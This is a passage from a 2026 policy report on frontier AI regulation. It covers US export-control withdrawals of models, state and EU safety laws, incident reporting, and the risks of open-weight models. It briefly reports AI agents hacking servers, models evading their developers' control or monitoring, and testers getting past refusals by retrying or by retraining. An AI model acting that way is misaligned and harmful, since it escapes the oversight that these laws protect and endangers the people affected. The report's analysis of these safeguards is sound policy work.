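Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four parts: how much the technique adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first part and low on the second. A shared scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. It would be more convincing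 if someone other than the developers maintained it.

### Was access to a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Such an "is informed" letter is confidential and needs no public notice, which explains how the department could move so quickly.

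Export rules are hard to apply to Fable because its users never receive the model. They type requests, and Anthropic's computers send back answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this problem. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology has been "released" to that person. BIS has said that merely potential access doesn't count as a release.

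The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Under these rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. It is hard to see why the rules should treat laborious reconstruction differently for AI models.

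Another theory treats each of a model's answers as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of showing that something was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items.

Mayer Brown also objects that a provision about military intelligence in a few countries is a strange basis for a rule that covered every foreigner. It adds that Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act because people generally assumed that BIS lacked power over remote access. In its November rule on rented computing power, BIS avoided calling the rental an export, which may mean that it still doubted the broader theory.

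Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a court little reason to rule quickly. The legal question therefore remains open, and other developers still face the threat of another letter.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

The government did not need a letter to limit the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick two days before the launch. On 26 June OpenAI released it to about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but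 not approval of each customer.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government requested the limit. The company also objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. The government therefore held back a release that the developer's own framework would have allowed. Such frameworks lack this kind of outside check. In early July the administration approved a broad launch.

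Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He had made that argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. What happened to Anthropic also puts pressure on other developers to volunteer.

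His employer is a progressive think tank opposed to the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same diagnosis on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

Conner's description seems right for June and July, but it is harder to say whether it still fits. In a licensing system, developers must get approval as a regular rule, and two cases in one month could also have been improvised during an alarm about hacking. It is impossible to tell which, because the government refuses to publish its rules.

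### The secret framework

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the order. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using the framework. De Mooy (2026) criticized the secrecy on 5 August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework still had not been disclosed.

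Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. These revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House declined in November to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement with the group.

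The NSA has good reason to keep its tests secret. If it published its hacking problems, developers could train models to fail them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the agency. That reasoning does not apply to the rules of the process, because publishing which models are covered, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal would not help attackers.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or delays a company while clearing a rival in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so it was natural to suspect retaliation. The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later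 somewhat weakens that suspicion, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the government.

### What Congress has proposed

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the government the power to review or stop frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the June order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. Biden's order required some developers to report their test results but gave nobody the power to hold up a release. Policy based on executive orders can change with each new president, or within a president's term.

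The main proposals differ a good deal in what they would do:

- **The Great American AI Act.** This appears to be the bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 that the law firm Pillsbury describes. It would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill in September 2025. Developers would have to submit advanced systems to a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing one without complying.
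- **The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.** Conner welcomes these more recent bills as early attempts to deal with the problems that June exposed.

In a March 2025 submission on the administration's AI policy, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that volunteered for a partnership with the federal government that included testing. At the time, volunteering carried little risk for a developer. Since June 2026, companies have had to consider that the government may delay their products because of what they show it, so they might now want firmer legal protection in return.

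Several senators have written to the administration to ask about the framework. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. On the night its models went offline, Anthropic also supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Because a critic of the administration and the company that lost its product both want such a power, the disagreement is mainly about who controls it and how.

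### Fast, but only in Washington

Commerce used the June letter to remove two of the world's most capable models from use in an evening, faster than any other layer has acted. Acting this fast would matter a great deal if a model were helping people attack hospitals that day. By comparison, the remote-access rule gives data centres 90 days to apply for a licence, and Congress has debated chip tracking for many months.

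The benefit of the speed is less clear in this case. If Anthropic's tests were sound, an attacker who lost Fable could have turned to a weaker American model or to Kimi, which a US government letter to Anthropic could not switch off. Defenders also lost access to Fable. The power to stop a release works best when a danger is unique to one American model, and the government would need good testing to know when that is the case.

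The letter offered almost no protection against loss of control. It restricted people by nationality, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using both models inside the company, where a dangerous system would probably first cause trouble. Blocking customers also does nothing about a system that is already acting outside its developer's control.

Other governments had no say in the withdrawal, although their citizens and companies also lost access to the models. As written, the licence requirement covered even the British institute, which had helped to test Fable weeks earlier. In an October article, Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the best-funded safety institute could lose access to the models it most needs to test, and the other members of the network would have to rely on whatever Washington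 chose to tell them.

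## Laws that bind frontier developers

Several governments now require the developers of the most capable AI models to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Some also require developers to publish and follow a safety framework. These duties are public, unlike the rules of the American testing framework. Most of the laws let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How a law picks out a frontier model

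Legislators cannot list the models they want to regulate, because new ones appear every few months. Most of them use the amount of computation in training instead, counted in FLOP. A developer can estimate it before training begins:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

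6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below the 10²⁶ that California, New York and South Korea use. No developer would cross the higher threshold by accident, because 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million on H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

California and New York also consider revenue, placing their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. In the European Union, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

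### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies frontier models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for this category, which can be before training ends. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

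The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework and then examines each model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the chapter describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report in which it argues that the model meets those criteria. It must also bring in outside evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model closely resembles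 one already shown to be safe.

The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Nobody could enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

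The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The US Commerce Department improvised a similar power in June, but the Commission's is set out in statute and covers only the European market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with the company as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or announced a formal investigation of one under these powers so far.

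The EU AI Office might not be able to manage many cases. Pour Demain, a European think tank, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The same article covers the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The package did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

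### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, as reproduced by AGORA). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its protection against theft. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

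SB 53 regulates more of what happens inside a company than most AI laws do. About every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Its published framework must also cover risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

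- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- engaged in "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The second and third items concern the model's own conduct, so SB 53 treats loss of control as a danger separate from misuse.

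Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page shows that the reporting channel is open. The reports are exempt from public records law, so the public cannot know how much anyone has used it. The state's first summary is due from 2027, and Johnson (2025) points out that it will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved.

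SB 53 also gives specific whistleblower protections to employees, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

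Only the Attorney General can seek the Act's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### The first cases against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced in August 2026 that his department was formally investigating OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

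Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, considers this a mistake. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

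If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and caused $20 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report this within days under the European Code. In California, the developer might have no duty to report it. That is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because regulators could learn from small incidents before a large one happens.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the two main accusations as deceptive safety claims and the creation of a public danger. Public nuisance is a very old legal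 doctrine that governments have also used against polluters and opioid manufacturers. It does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, so general law may reach conduct that SB 53 missed, although no court has decided this yet.

Another complaint fits SB 53 better. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of loss of control. If the promise was in OpenAI's legal framework, breaking it would violate SB 53 even if the models were safe. The law is strongest in cases like this, where an outsider can compare a company's published promise with what it published later.

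### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows SB 53. The two laws use the same thresholds and the same phrase about evading control.

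The differences are mostly in how the state will supervise developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a proportionate share of the office's running costs. New York's regulator will therefore have a budget that grows with its workload, which Brussels lacks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

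The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. An earlier version required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois restored the audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that an independent auditor will examine each large developer annually, and that neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The state can ask for the whole report, whereas Liam Byrne's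 committee in the House of Commons has not obtained that much information from Anthropic.

### China and South Korea

China regulated generative AI before any of these places did. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, have no threshold for computation or revenue. Before offering the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its system with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice the company needs the regulator's acceptance before launch, so China's rules come closest to licensing.

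Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. The tests concern the content of answers much more than a model's ability to help make a weapon or resist its overseers. The Measures also exempt companies that do not offer their models to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment.

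The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers the larger dangers. The revised version discusses the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and makes preventing loss of control over AI one of its principles. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalty.

The binding rules allow the authorities to suspend a service, while fines come from other laws. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for the most serious violations. Separate rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Enforcement has been active but has had other targets. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than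 3,500 AI products for offences such as offering tools to undress people in photographs.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores such an order, and the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, so it is not due to fine anyone before 2027.

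| | European Union | California | New York | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 | January 2026, with fines from 2027 at the earliest |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | 10²⁶ FLOP; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Same as California | Public services able to influence opinion | 10²⁶ FLOP and further conditions |
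| Published framework | Summary where necessary, under the Code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Usually 4 hours, for cybersecurity incidents | No fixed deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, for staff who manage risk | None in the Act | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
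| Outside audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | No | No | Review by the regulator before launch | No |
| Internal deployment covered | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Not expressly |
| Loss of control named | In the Code | Yes | Yes | Only in non-binding guidance | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | 30 million won |

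The European entry for internal deployment reads "partly" because the AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but a developer preparing a model for release must still consider the risks that arise while building it.

### Enforcing the company's own rules

A law that makes a company follow its own framework is only as strict as the framework. If xAI had included the limit on lying described above in its SB 53 framework, California could have fined it for releasing a model that lied in 55 per cent of cases on the honesty test, but the framework would have permitted one that lied in 45 per cent.

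SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider" a model's score is harder to break, and harder to prosecute, than a promise never to release a model above a certain score. A company that drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, must publish and justify the change, but the law gives the state no power to reject it. Developers can also keep the framework the law requires separate from their fuller safety policy, as OpenAI does, in which case the state might be able to enforce only the framework.

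The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that auditors in Illinois will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a perfect audit report.

Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of the frameworks gives this some support, since a legislature that had copied Anthropic's safety levels into law in 2023 would now be enforcing a scheme that Anthropic has largely rewritten. The more modest case in SB 53's preamble is that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The main effect of the laws is therefore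 to bring careless companies up to the standard most already meet.

There was also a political reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A bill by Andrew Gounardes, now in the New York State Senate, would go further by requiring the state's new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. That would fix the main weakness, but the office would have to decide what level of safety is enough, which every American legislature has so far avoided.

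In Europe, the Code also lets companies choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. But the AI Office can question those criteria, test the model and order changes, so a weak framework can draw further scrutiny. The effect depends on whether the office uses these powers.

### What the thresholds miss

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and about 3 per cent of the American one. Yet DeepSeek built its near-frontier model of January 2025 on V3, so a developer can be near the frontier without reaching either threshold.

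Training methods keep improving, so reaching the same capability takes less computation each year, and distillation from a larger model can reduce the amount further. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate training data, while SB 53 mentions only the original training run and later modifications. No threshold counts the computation a model uses after release, although letting a model work longer on a problem can make it much more capable.

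California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's preamble that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own and designate individual models, so the European rules are much better suited to a surprise like DeepSeek's.

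The case for keeping a FLOP threshold is its simplicity. A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, and an outsider can estimate it from the size of the data centre. Capability is what matters, but measuring it takes the laborious tests described above, and a company could hardly know before training whether a law based on capability would apply. A low compute threshold combined with a power to add or exempt particular models seems the best compromise, and among these laws only the European one has both.

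### Duplication and cost

Industry's main objection is that developers must satisfy many similar laws at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules. After one serious incident, a company could face a 72-hour deadline in New York, a 15-day deadline in California and several possible deadlines in Europe, each with its own definition of a reportable incident. Lawyers would have to work through all of them while engineers were still investigating.

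The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a company can write one framework for all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and regards them as a de facto national standard. California and New York both accept a system card in place of a separate transparency report, and both can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. A few compliance lawyers are a minor expense for a company that spends $140 million on one training run. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the technology lobby's campaign against the Illinois law, which suggests they did not expect it to be ruinous.

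The objection that the laws add little is harder to answer. If they mostly require what leading companies already do, compliance costs those companies little because it changes little. Beyond that, the laws add penalties for misleading statements, confidential reports on internal use, protection for whistleblowers and, in Illinois, audits. These are useful, but a fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. Much will depend on how officials use the information they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will influence AI governance well beyond the state.

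### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one or remove them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to use funding conditions and their own rules against them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested every such move since. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This seems right as a general rule, since an executive order is not a statute and only valid federal law can displace a state's.

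The more serious attempts are therefore in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Examples of the laws it would override include a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. LawAI calls the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposes passing it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

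Obernolte, Trahan and others followed it on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting, risk assessment and independent audits, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Such a law would be stricter on audits than California's or New York's. A national law could also correct SB 53's narrow definition of an incident by setting a broader one for the whole country.

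As of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal. SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect in four weeks. The danger for the web of prevention is that Congress could remove the state laws before federal officials were ready to receive reports and enforce new duties. The United States, home to most frontier developers, would then temporarily have no frontier safety law.

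## Openly released models and the barriers that remain

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on someone controlling access to a model. These safeguards don't work on open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run them privately. The barriers that remain are mostly outside the AI industry. In biology, for example, someone who gets advice from a model still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

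### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model can filter answers, ban users, repair a weakness for everyone at once or switch the model off. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People who run their own copy can leave out the filters, and they have no account to ban. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, and taking down the official download does not remove existing copies.

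Refusal training remains in a downloaded model because it is part of the weights, but users can often remove it easily with further training. Sometimes they only need to retry a request. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past these refusals with a few more attempts.

Governments also have less power over openly released models. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and the US Commerce Department can restrict one by letter, but neither can retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the White House's secret testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

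Controls on computing power hardly help at this stage, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 10 chips

Two standard eight-chip servers would hold the model and leave enough memory to run it. They would cost $32 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The November rule on rented computing power starts at the equivalent of about 758 H100s and applies only to companies from certain countries.

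### Stolen and copied models

A thief who copies a closed model's weights escapes the same safeguards. Unlike with an open release, the public, and perhaps the developer, may not know that the copy exists. The thief also gets the newest model immediately. A leak can then make the copied weights available to anyone. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta was sharing only with approved researchers, appeared on a public forum about a week after the model was announced.

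Distilling a model from its answers is slower than stealing it but requires no break-in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Forkast connects this accusation to Anthropic's earlier complaint about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| | Openly released model | Stolen model | Model trained on another's answers |
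|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Anyone with enough chips | The thief, and anyone the thief shares it with | Its new developer, and everyone if that developer publishes it |
| Original developer's filters | No effect | No effect | May keep some dangerous answers out of the training data |
| Best chance to intervene | Before release | Security at the developer | Spotting suspicious accounts |

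In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to write attack code (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model scored 32.2 per cent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation could account for the gap. If Fable's filters withheld its most dangerous answers, a model distilled from Fable would have had few of them to learn from.

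That explanation is plausible but unproven, and any such protection was short-lived. Three months later, Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking. American agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI had all stepped up efforts against distillation that autumn, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* in the Chinese technology column DoNews, and some observers had concluded that Chinese open models would fall behind without distillation. The new model makes that conclusion harder to believe, although it was built on Kimi K3 and would have inherited whatever K3 had learned.

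### Months behind the frontier

Researchers measure an open model's lag by finding the first closed model to reach the same score and counting the time since that closed model's release. The result depends on the test and on when they measure.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
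| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |

The Epoch figures come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, an American research institute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open model and Amazon's Ergo as the leading American one. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

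Some of these numbers probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. On AISI's hacking tests, however, the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute found for open models released between January and September 2025. It is uncertain whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in closed models in April 2026.

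A safeguard that works only on closed models therefore delays misuse by months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so if the lag is three to ten months, anyone will be able to run a model of similar ability without Fable's filters starting sometime between February and September 2027. None of the lag estimates measures biology, though, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects.

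The delay is useful if people use it. AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. But they have to work fast. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

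### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtering before release

A developer cannot add reliable safeguards after publishing a model, so it has to make the model less dangerous beforehand. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses several ways to reduce the risk, including removing harmful material from the training data, making safeguards harder to train away and releasing a model in stages. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, delaying the weights because of the model's hacking ability.

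While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced this to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, in which the model practises and is rewarded for success. It responded by removing both and keeping the ordinary programming tasks.

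To see what difference this made, Moonshot gave models the source code of real programs with recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel, and asked them to take control of the software with its protections switched on. Each model had three attempts. The results, including those that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, were:

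| Model | Tasks solved |
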